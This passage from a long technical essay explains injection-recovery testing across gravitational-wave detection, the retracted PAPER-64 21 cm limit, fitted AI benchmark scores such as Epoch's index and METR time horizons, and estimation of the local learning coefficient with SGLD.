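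The teams also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors, and found no disturbance that could explain the event. A loud burst of noise had occurred at Livingston nine seconds earlier, but the signal remained after they removed the noise. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the merger of two black holes, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the case was strong enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting of 300 people in California, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was artificial.

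### What the analysts had got right

The search found the signal at the right time and correctly rejected noise as an explanation, but the estimates of the source were less successful. The artificial signal represented a black hole of 24.8 solar masses and a neutron star of 1.74 solar masses, not two black holes.

The estimates made before the envelope was opened varied a lot between models of the wave. Abadie and colleagues report that intervals wide enough to include the results from all the models contained most of the true values, including the time, the sky position and the "chirp mass". The analysts also correctly inferred that at least one object was spinning fast, with its axis tilted relative to the orbit. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration is less favourable about the sky position, saying the source was nowhere near Canis Major. Both accounts could be true if the combined region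 was much larger than the constellation.

The chirp mass is easier to measure than the separate masses because it largely determines how quickly the wave's frequency rises. For masses m₁ and m₂, it is

(m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

The true masses give a chirp mass of 4.96 solar masses, but so do two equal objects of 5.7 solar masses each. Analysts need finer details of the wave to tell these cases apart, and those details depend on the mass ratio, the spins and the accuracy of the model.

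### Errors in the injected signal

Errors came from the injection itself as well as from the analysts' models. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (Aasi, Abadie and colleagues, 2013) lists three problems with the injection.

Physicists calculate these waves as a series of corrections to Newton's theory of gravity. The injected signal included corrections only up to 2.5 order, which gives results unlike those of the neighbouring orders. None of the analysts' models stopped at that order, and this mismatch strongly biased their estimate of the mass ratio. The injected signal also had the wrong sign at Hanford and Livingston, so it did not match the signal at Virgo, which biased the estimates of sky position and of other quantities that depend on comparing detectors. (The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's earlier account mentions a wrong sign at only one detector.) A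 software bug had also set one term in the wave's phase to zero.

Aasi and colleagues repeated the analysis with models that stopped at 2.5 order and had the same wrong sign. The model that allowed for spin estimated the heavier object at 25.0 solar masses, with a 90% interval from 22.3 to 27.1. The model that assumed no spin gave two black holes of about 5.7 and 5.0 solar masses, and its interval for the chirp mass ran from 4.60 to 4.66, well below the true 4.96. So the injection caused part of the original difficulty, but an analyst who ignored spin would have been confidently wrong even after correcting for it. The data very strongly favoured the model with spin, so comparing the models would have exposed this mistake.

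When an analysis fails to recover an injected value, the fault may lie in either the analysis or the injection. In another LIGO test, the team simulated two neutron stars 5.9 megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years), but the most complete model gave a 90% interval of 3.2 to 4.0 megaparsecs for the distance. Aasi and colleagues could not say whether the cause was unusual noise, a brief fault in a detector or a mistake in the injection.

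Testers should therefore check the artificial signal before relying on it. They can generate it with a second, independently written program, analyse it without noise, and compare what the instrument recorded with what they meant to add. These checks would probably have caught the wrong sign and the missing term. They could still miss a badly designed test, such as the one behind an upper limit that the PAPER-64 radio telescope team later retracted.

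Records of injections can also help show that a signal is real. On 14 September 2015, LIGO made the first direct detection of gravitational waves, from the merger of two black holes. Weinstein recalls that many people suspected another secret test, even after hearing that nobody had set up a team to run one. They checked the channel that records injections and found none.

### Injections in gravitational-wave catalogues

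Moving the mirrors tests the detector's physical response but takes up observing time. Analysts therefore use software to add most artificial signals to the recorded data, much as the Kepler team added most of its signals to finished brightness records. Analysts use these signals to measure how much of the universe a search covers.

Abadie and colleagues added many simulated merger signals to the detector data, with random positions, orientations and distances, and calculated the share they detected at each distance. Adding up these shares over all distances gives the sensitive volume. For pairs of neutron stars, the search reached an average of about 18 megaparsecs, or a volume of 23,000 cubic megaparsecs. Over 0.43 years of usable data, that makes about 10,000 cubic megaparsec-years. If mergers happened 2.3 times per 10,000 cubic megaparsec-years, the search would have a 90% chance of detecting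 at least one. It found none, which gives a rough upper limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per cubic megaparsec per year. Combining this search with earlier ones lowered the published limit to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

The team estimated that the detectors' calibration left an uncertainty of 14% in distance, which is about 40% in volume because volume grows with the cube of distance. They also injected signals from spinning black holes, although their search used only models without spin. The search missed more of these signals, which raised the upper limits by about 16%. Injecting signals that the search's model does not describe is a useful way to measure the effect of simplifying the model.

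Now that detections are common, researchers use injections to correct the counts as well as to set limits. GWTC-4.0, a catalogue that the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations released in 2025, added 128 candidates from about eight months of observing and brought the total to 218. Heavier pairs of black holes produce stronger waves, so the detectors find them at greater distances. For fairly light pairs, doubling both masses increases the searchable volume by a factor of about 5.7, so an uncorrected catalogue would make heavy black holes seem much more common than they are. After using injections to correct for this, the collaborations estimated that 14 to 26 pairs of black holes merge per cubic gigaparsec per year.

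### Masked parameters in cosmology

Because cosmologists cannot change the expansion rate or matter density of the real universe, one group can simulate a universe, keep its parameters secret and ask other groups to recover them. The noise and galaxies are artificial, but the secrecy still prevents analysts from adjusting their methods until they get the right answer.

In 2020, Takahiro Nishimichi and colleagues published a challenge of this kind. They simulated galaxies over about a hundred times the volume of BOSS, a large survey of real galaxies. The larger volume made random errors about ten times smaller, so any bias in the theory was easier to see. Two teams working separately recovered the true values of the Hubble constant, the density of matter and the strength of galaxy clustering within statistical errors of less than 1%.

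Beyond-2pt, a challenge whose first results appeared in 2024, tested methods that use more than the usual statistic, which measures how often pairs of galaxies lie a given distance apart. Some use the empty regions between galaxies, and others fit the whole map of galaxies at once. Participants received simulated catalogues whose parameters were hidden, and several methods recovered the parameters without noticeable bias. This is good evidence that the methods work, provided real galaxies follow the underlying matter as the simulated ones do.

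## An injection test that gave the wrong answer

PAPER-64 was an array of 64 radio antennas in South Africa that looked for hydrogen from the era when the first galaxies were forming. Neutral hydrogen emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres. The expansion of the universe has stretched those emitted about 600 million years after the Big Bang (a redshift of 8.4) to about two metres. Variations in their brightness would show how the first galaxies heated and ionised the gas around them. But the foreground, radio emission from the Milky Way and other galaxies, is 10,000 to 100,000 times brighter.

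*PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization* (Ali, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) used observations from a 135-day campaign to set an upper limit on the strength of these variations. Astronomers express this strength, or power, as a squared temperature. The new limit was (22.4 mK)², compared with the previous best of (41 mK)², where 1 mK is a thousandth of a degree. For typical models, it implied that the hydrogen was warmer than about 4 kelvin, compared with 1.5 kelvin if nothing had heated it. The team's injection test indicated that the power estimation step removed less than 2% of the signal, but in 2018 they retracted the limit because the analysis had lost about 99.99% of it.

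The team had called the limit conservative because some foreground remained in the data, and foreground can only add power. That reasoning accounts for contamination, but not for signal that the analysis removes. If an analysis removes 99.99% of the signal unnoticed, a true power of 100,000 mK² is measured as 10 mK², and the reported upper limit can be far below the true power.

### Weights estimated from the same data

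The analysis used 20 neighbouring frequency channels. The foreground changes smoothly with frequency, so it raises or lowers many channels together. The hydrogen signal varies much more from channel to channel, because each frequency comes from gas at a different distance. A covariance matrix, here a 20 × 20 table, shows how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Multiplying the data by the inverse of this matrix shrinks the patterns with the most variance, which should mostly be foreground. A final normalisation restores the scale of the signal. With the true covariance matrix, this method gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the signal's power.

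Nobody knew the true matrix, so the team estimated it by averaging over the same data they would weight. Such an estimate includes chance patterns as well as real ones. If the hydrogen signal happens to be strong in some combination of channels during those hours, the matrix assigns that combination a high variance and the weighting suppresses it. The normalisation doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the weights were independent of the data.

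Cheng, Parsons and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a toy model in *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum* (2018). They simulated 100 time steps in 20 channels, using a smooth wave as the foreground and random noise as the hydrogen signal. The weighting removed the foreground, but the recovered signal was slightly too weak. When they averaged every four time steps together, leaving 25 independent samples, the loss became much larger.

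A simplified case shows how quickly this gets worse. If the data are pure random noise, with equal power in p channels and N independent samples, the average share of the power that survives is

(N − p + 1)(N − p + 2) / [N(N + 1)].

With 20 channels, 96% of the power remains if there are 1,000 samples, 66% if there are 100, and 6.5% if there are 25. With 20 samples, the minimum needed to invert the matrix, 0.5% remains. Adding one bright foreground barely changes these figures.

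PAPER-64 had 20 channels and, by the team's own count, roughly 20 independent samples. The real analysis was more complicated than this formula because it combined recordings from different nights and pairs of antennas, but it was clearly in the dangerous range. There were so few independent samples because a filter averaged the data over time to reduce noise. Ali and colleagues knew that this could cause signal loss, and they weakened the filter to keep more independent samples, cutting its effective averaging time from 57 minutes to 31. They relied on the injection test to show that the remaining loss was small.

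### The missing cross-terms

Call the real data x and the injected signal e. The analysis receives their sum, r = x + e, and calculates a weighting matrix R from r. Let Q be the matrix that picks out the power at one length scale. Before normalisation, the output is

r†RQRr = x†RQRx + e†RQRe + x†RQRe + e†RQRx,

where the dagger turns a column of numbers into a row and takes complex conjugates. The first term comes from the data and the second from the injected signal. The last two are cross-terms, which contain both.

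The team compared only the second term with the power they had injected. They assumed that the cross-terms would average to zero because x and e were independent. That would have been true for fixed weights, but R depends on both x and e.

A small example shows why this makes the cross-terms negative. Suppose the data and the injected signal each have a power of 1 in two combinations of channels. Over the available time steps, they happen to have a correlation of +0.5 in combination A and −0.5 in combination B. The power of their sum is 3 in A and 1 in B. The weighting divides each amplitude by this power, so it multiplies the power by 1/9 in A and by 1 in B. After normalisation, the result is an average in which B counts nine times as much as A:

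| | Combination A | Combination B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-terms | +1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |

With equal weights, the cross-terms would cancel and the total would be 2, but the weighting favours the combination in which the data and the signal partly cancel. The signal term is still 1, so a test based only on this term would show no loss. With correlations of +0.9 and −0.9, the total falls to 0.21, well below the power of the injected signal alone. Such strong correlations would be rare in a combination chosen in advance. But when there are about as many channels as independent samples, the data and the signal will usually almost cancel in at least one combination.

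Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in the PAPER-64 data. When the injected signal was much weaker than the data, the weights depended almost entirely on the data, and the cross-terms scattered around zero. When it was much stronger, the weights depended almost entirely on the injected signal, and the cross-terms were relatively unimportant. At intermediate strengths, the cross-terms were negative and almost as large as the signal term. The signal term matched the injected power, but the total output was about 10,000 times lower.

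Their revised test used 50 injection strengths, with 20 random signals at each. For each strength, they recorded the range of total outputs, then worked out which strengths could have produced an output as low as the real one. At one length scale, an output of 10⁵ could have come from a true signal of up to about 10⁹ in the same units.

### Two errors that hid the problem

The team had also made the error bars too small. They calculated the error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing values at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average varies between draws. Each draw contained about 700 time steps, but the filter had made neighbouring steps nearly identical. If 700 values contain only 20 independent ones, bootstrapping this way makes the estimated error of their average about six times too small. Cheng and colleagues found that the original procedure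 underestimated the errors in power by a factor of about five in simulated noise and about three in the real data.

A comparison with the expected noise should have revealed this, because correct error bars cannot be smaller than the instrument's noise allows. But the team's formula for that noise was also wrong. For example, it counted all 135 days of the campaign, although the analysis multiplied two half-sized data sets with uneven coverage, which reduced the effective number to about 47. It also counted 51 pairs of antennas, although the analysis grouped them in a way that reduced the effective number to about 32. Correcting these and other errors raised the predicted noise power by a factor of about seven.

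The error bars had seemed consistent with the noise because both were too low. Cheng and colleagues think the team might have noticed the suspiciously low limit more easily if the rest of the analysis had been right. They found the mistakes in the noise formula by simulating pure noise in several independent ways. The simulations agreed with one another but not with the formula. After the corrections, simulated noise run through the whole analysis matched the prediction.

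### Designing a sound injection test

The tester should inject the signal before any step that adapts to the data, such as estimating a covariance matrix, fitting a filter or choosing a threshold, and then rerun each of those steps on the combined data. The original PAPER-64 test recalculated the covariance matrix but added the signal after the time filter. When Cheng and colleagues injected the signal before the filter instead, the estimated loss increased, although neglecting the cross-terms had a larger effect.

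The test should also use the total output, because that is all an analyst has when measuring real data. Separating the output into terms can help explain a loss, but no single term can show that the analysis is lossless. For an upper limit, the tester should find the strongest signal that could still produce an output as low as the one observed.

The injected signals must include strengths well above the measured output. If the analysis might remove 99.99% of a signal, the true signal could be 10,000 times stronger than the output. Ali and colleagues had reported the loss for the range of powers in their final result, which would be the right range only if the loss were small. Testing only very weak and very strong signals would also have missed the large negative cross-terms at intermediate strengths.

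Each signal strength also needs to be tested with many random signals, because the loss depends on how closely a particular signal happens to resemble the data. The signal's shape matters too, and Cheng and colleagues caution that their correction assumes a particular structure for a signal that nobody has yet measured.

Avoiding the adaptive step may be better than correcting for it. Cheng and colleagues tried several milder forms of weighting, such as turning down only the three strongest patterns. These greatly reduced the signal loss, but the limits were at best slightly better than with equal weights. Another option is to estimate the weights from different data, such as other pairs of antennas, much as Regier's cross-fitting uses separate simulations to estimate a network's errors. An earlier PAPER analysis did something similar and was probably less affected by signal loss.

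### The revised limits and HERA

*A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64* (Kolopanis, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) used equal weights, dropped several other steps that could lose signal, and used mostly independently written software. Its best limit was (200 mK)² at a redshift of 8.37, about 80 times higher in power than the retracted one. The original weighting had removed so much signal that correcting for the loss would have given a much weaker limit than this. However, the re-analysis started from data that the team had already compressed and calibrated, and did not investigate whether the compression had introduced errors.

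PAPER's successor, the Hydrogen Epoch of Reionization Array (HERA), set up a dedicated team to test its analysis. In *Validation of the HERA Phase I Epoch of Reionization 21 cm Power* (2021), Aguirre, Murray and colleagues simulated a hydrogen signal, foregrounds, noise and most of the instrument's known faults. They made the signal unrealistically strong so that the analysis should detect it clearly, then ran nearly the whole analysis, from calibration to final result. *First Results from HERA Phase I* (2021) explains that testing the steps together matters because they can interact and lose signal in ways that separate tests would miss.

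The analysis recovered the input to within the noise on the length scales where the foreground did not dominate. The tests revealed several small losses, which the team corrected. The largest, 11% in one frequency band and 15% in another, came from calibration. The measured power typically depends on the fourth power of the error in an antenna's gain, so a gain that is 3% too high lowers the measured power by about 11%.

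A separate group then received two simulated data sets, only one of which contained a hydrogen signal, without knowing which was which. At first they could not tell the sets apart, because their software had discarded channels that the main analysis had deliberately filled in, which created false power in both. After a limited discussion of how to read the files, they fixed this and identified the set with the signal. The discussion made the test less blind, but the initial failure exposed a misunderstanding between the two teams. The test covered only the last part of the analysis, because the group received data that were already calibrated and averaged.

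Aguirre and colleagues say that they tested the software, not the real data. Their simulations omitted undetected radio interference and differences between antennas, used only one shape of hydrogen signal, and included only one full-size data set. PAPER-64's test used real data but compared the wrong quantities, a mistake that HERA's simulated test would probably have caught.

HERA later used 94 nights of data from its first phase to set a limit of 457 mK² at a redshift of 7.9, slightly lower than the 500 mK² limit that PAPER had retracted. This limit ruled out models in which the hydrogen stayed cold while galaxies were ionising it, so PAPER may well have been right that something had heated the gas, even though its data did not support that conclusion.

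*First Results from HERA Phase II* (Abdurashidova, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported the first limits from the upgraded array, based on two weeks of data, and tested the analysis with an expanded set of simulations. The lowest limit was 1,780 mK² at a redshift of 7.05. The main obstacle was stray signal passing between neighbouring antennas, which was worse than in the first phase. As of November 2025, the first-phase limits were still the lowest from any experiment at redshifts of about 8 and 10. In October 2026, *When precise inference is wrong* used the limits from both phases to test models of early galaxies.

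## Ability scores fitted to AI benchmark results

Like the strength of the hydrogen signal, an AI system's ability has to be inferred. Testers record which tasks the system solved, fit a statistical model to those results, and publish one of the model's parameters as the system's score.

### The item response formula

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that scores people on tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Its usual formula gives the probability that someone with ability θ solves a question, or item, of difficulty b:

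P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. With a = 2, ability θ = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, the probability is 73%.

The results can't determine all of these numbers. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10, dividing every discrimination by 10, and then adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. In the example, a = 0.2, θ = 115 and b = 110 also give 73%. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore structurally unidentifiable, and the analyst has to choose them. A recovery test must put the true and recovered abilities on the same scale before comparing them.

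The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that the total score then contains all the information about ability. Two AI systems that each solve 60 of the same 100 tasks get the same ability score, even if they solve different ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses the item response formula but treats each benchmark as one item, so the formula predicts a percentage score. A least-squares fit, with a small penalty on large values, estimates every system's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together.

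The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible combinations were missing. The fit can still compare two systems that share no benchmark, through other systems that were scored on both systems' benchmarks. Setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

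In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a score a third higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's does not mean that Fable 5.2 is a third more capable. Differences between scores can be compared, and the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. However, this comparison depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve, and using the line could stretch parts of the scale differently.

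### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit this curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates h and the slope β. METR calls h the system's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Because the difficulties come from human times, the horizon is in minutes or hours, and nobody has to choose a zero or a unit for the scale.

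The first version used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Readers can easily mistake these fitted numbers for observations. In a data table from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the harder FrontierMath. Those scores are observations, but its index value of 142 is a fitted parameter. METR observes successes, failures and most of the human times. It then fits the horizons, and gets the doubling time from a second fit to those horizons.

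### A planted acceleration

Nobody knows a real system's true capability, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated results. In one set-up, they created 600 systems and 30 benchmarks spread over a simulated ten-year period and gave each system scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They made capabilities start rising faster at a chosen date, then fitted their model to the scores and searched the estimated capabilities for a change in trend.

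When all the systems sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method falsely reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the settings. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alerts would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alert as a reason to investigate further.

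On the real data, the method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2. A later METR study of Anthropic relied partly on the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the study estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. METR also had access to evidence from inside Anthropic, so the 38% false-alarm rate does not apply directly to its conclusion.

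The simulation was easier than the real problem in at least two ways. It generated scores from the same formula that the fit assumed, with one capability per system, so it could not reveal whether that formula is wrong for real scores. It also discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which removed most of the effects of saturation. Ho and colleagues reported how well they detected the trend but not how closely the fit recovered each system's capability, so the test provides little evidence about whether a two-point lead on the index is real.

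### An improvement that lowered the score

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours but had failed a few very short tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data so that the system succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change could only improve its results.

The two-parameter curve caused this. A logistic curve with a steep slope predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallow. A shallow curve also falls slowly at the other end, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The true horizon was unknown, but the test still exposed an error because a decrease could not have been correct.

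METR also tested the effect of errors in the human times. It estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR added about as much random error as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. Extrapolating backwards suggested that error-free times would lower the published horizon by 25–40%. Unlike the result of an injection-recovery test, this estimate could not be checked against a known answer, since nobody knows the horizon that error-free times would give. METR hoped to use simulations for this later.

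### Too few tasks, and too many alike

METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks from only 79 families of similar tasks, and each system attempts a task about eight times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems with an item response model that also estimated each task's difficulty for AI. If repeated attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. If the correlation between attempts were 0.7, for example, eight attempts would provide only as much information as about 1.4 independent ones.

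A few tasks can change a score substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the change came from five machine-learning tasks that the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR (2026) reported that switching to a larger suite in January 2026 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

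METR's intervals do reflect this problem, and are very wide as a result, because METR calculates them by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. Sharing information between systems can help. In METR's tests on task families left out of the fit, a single slope for all systems predicted success better than a separate slope for each, probably because there were too few tasks to estimate each one well.

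Epoch's method has a different problem when only a few systems have taken a benchmark and most of them scored near zero, as can happen with a new benchmark. Ho and colleagues think this makes their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks too high. Related items also affect the index. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. After rescaling, the abilities from their model matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's figures may be better measures of relative ability than of the length of task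 a system can do.

### When a system solves every task

Suppose a system solves all ten tasks in a test, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The likelihood of its ability is

L(θ) = [1 / (1 + e^(−θ))]¹⁰.

The likelihood is 0.62 at θ = 3, 0.94 at θ = 5 and 0.9995 at θ = 10. It keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it, so no finite ability maximises it. The results rule out low abilities but cannot set an upper limit.

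A prior makes the ability estimate finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability is 1.6. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.3, about twice as high for the same results. If the analyst instead caps the ability at some value, the estimate will equal the cap.

METR's formula has the same problem. If a system solved every task in a suite whose longest task took 30 hours, a steep enough curve would fit a horizon of 31 hours as well as one of 31 years. If a system solved nothing, its horizon would have no lower limit. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes dropping three early systems from a reanalysis because they had never solved any of the private tasks.

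Ability estimates become less precise well before a model reaches a perfect score. In the item response formula, a task contributes Fisher information of a²P(1 − P) about ability, where a is the task's discrimination and P is the chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred tasks at P = 50% give a standard error of 0.2, but a hundred at P = 98% give 0.71. Opus 4.6 had a milder form of this problem. Its fitted curve implies about a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, so METR had no tasks that it would almost always fail. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

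Harder tasks make ability scores identifiable again, as they did in METR's November update, but they are expensive to build and time. Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks, and it publishes a system's score for a field such as mathematics only if the system scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

### One number and real work

Even perfect recovery of simulated abilities would not show that real AI systems have a single ability. Ho and colleagues' own results show that they don't, at least not exactly. Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini systems tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they chose one number for simplicity and that it still predicts most scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.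 That seems to justify using the index as a summary, but not using it to choose a system for a particular job.

The time horizon also varies between kinds of work. In a reply to critics, METR (2026) says horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. METR also says it cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample. METR's data support part of this. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's software, so what counts as a "one-hour task" can depend heavily on who does it. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six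 systems on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

METR replies that the rate of growth matters more than any one system's horizon. This answer works if the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant. If horizons on real work were always a tenth as long as those on benchmarks, they would reach any given length only about a year later at the current doubling time. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique published in November 2026, argues from OpenAI's internal usage data that the gap is growing. It reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on real work at the company grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that holds more widely, the doubling time is wrong for real work, and simulating more benchmark results could not reveal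 the error.

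## Neural networks whose complexity can be calculated exactly

Nobody knows the true time horizon of a real AI system, so nobody can check METR's estimates against it. Researchers have the same problem with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a trained neural network is. But mathematicians can calculate the coefficient exactly for one simple family of networks, even ones with 100 million parameters, so researchers can test their estimates on those networks.

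### Volume scaling

A network's loss measures how badly it fits the data. Around a minimum of the loss, some nearby parameter settings have a loss within ε of the minimum. As the permitted error ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region, roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the region where the loss is at most ε runs from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, it runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the region for w² by a factor of 100, but the region for w⁴ by a factor of only 10.

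With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. A loss of w₁²w₂² also has two parameters, but its λ is 1/2. Either parameter can take any value if the other is close enough to zero, so the region is a cross along the two axes. If both parameters must lie between −1 and 1, its area is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), and the logarithm grows too slowly to change the exponent.

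If the data determine all d parameters of a model separately, λ is d/2. A direction in parameter space that doesn't affect the output, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, adds nothing to λ. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea from Sumio Watanabe's work to deep networks. They interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the permitted error halves. They also prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, though such changes can alter the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix.

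### What researchers read from it

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives the standard result from Watanabe's theory that a Bayesian model with coefficient λ, trained on n examples, has an expected excess error of about λ/n on new data. The result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, so it does not transfer directly to a single trained network. Still, Lau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero.

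Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, estimate the coefficient repeatedly during training. They take a rise as a sign that the network's solution has become more complex, and a fall as a sign that it has become simpler. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that changes in the estimate have coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. Researchers can also study how a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, develops by varying only its weights.

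*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the method to transformer language models, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to stages of reinforcement learning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling to estimate related quantities in a reward model with nine billion parameters.

### Estimating the coefficient

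Measuring the volume directly is impossible with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near the trained ones, w*, and calculate

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*),

where n is the number of examples and β is 1/ln n. The samples should come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where L is the loss. This distribution favours settings with a low loss, and γ controls how strongly it favours those close to w*.

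Suppose γ is negligible. With a loss of w², the samples have a variance of 1/(2nβ), which is also the average loss. Multiplying this by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. Multiplying either loss by ten doesn't change these results, because the samples then stay closer to the minimum.

But γ can distort the result. With a loss of w², the estimate is nβ/(2nβ + γ), so if γ equals 2nβ, the estimate is 1/4, which is the correct value for w⁴. Finite data can also cause errors. For w₁²w₂² on the square between −1 and 1, even perfect sampling with a million examples and no γ term gives about 0.42 instead of 0.5, because the formula for the low-loss area contains a logarithm.

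Most researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Pick a small random batch of examples and calculate g, the gradient of the average loss on that batch.
3. Replace w with w − (δ/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √δ·z, where δ is the step size and z is random normal noise.
4. Record the loss, then repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
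5. Discard the early losses and average the rest.

The gradient moves the chain downhill, the γ term pulls it back towards the start, and the noise spreads it out. The Markov chain methods described earlier correct for their step size by rejecting some proposals. Because this correction would require calculating the loss on the whole dataset at every step, SGLD skips it, and its answer can therefore depend on δ.

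### Why the convergence guarantees fail

Proofs that SGLD samples correctly generally require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum, a condition that neural networks can easily violate.

With a loss of w⁴, the gradient is 4w³. If δnβ is 0.01, each step without noise or the γ term moves w to w − 0.02w³. A chain at 5 moves to 2.5, which is closer to the minimum. A chain at 20 overshoots to −140, and the next step takes it to about 54,700.

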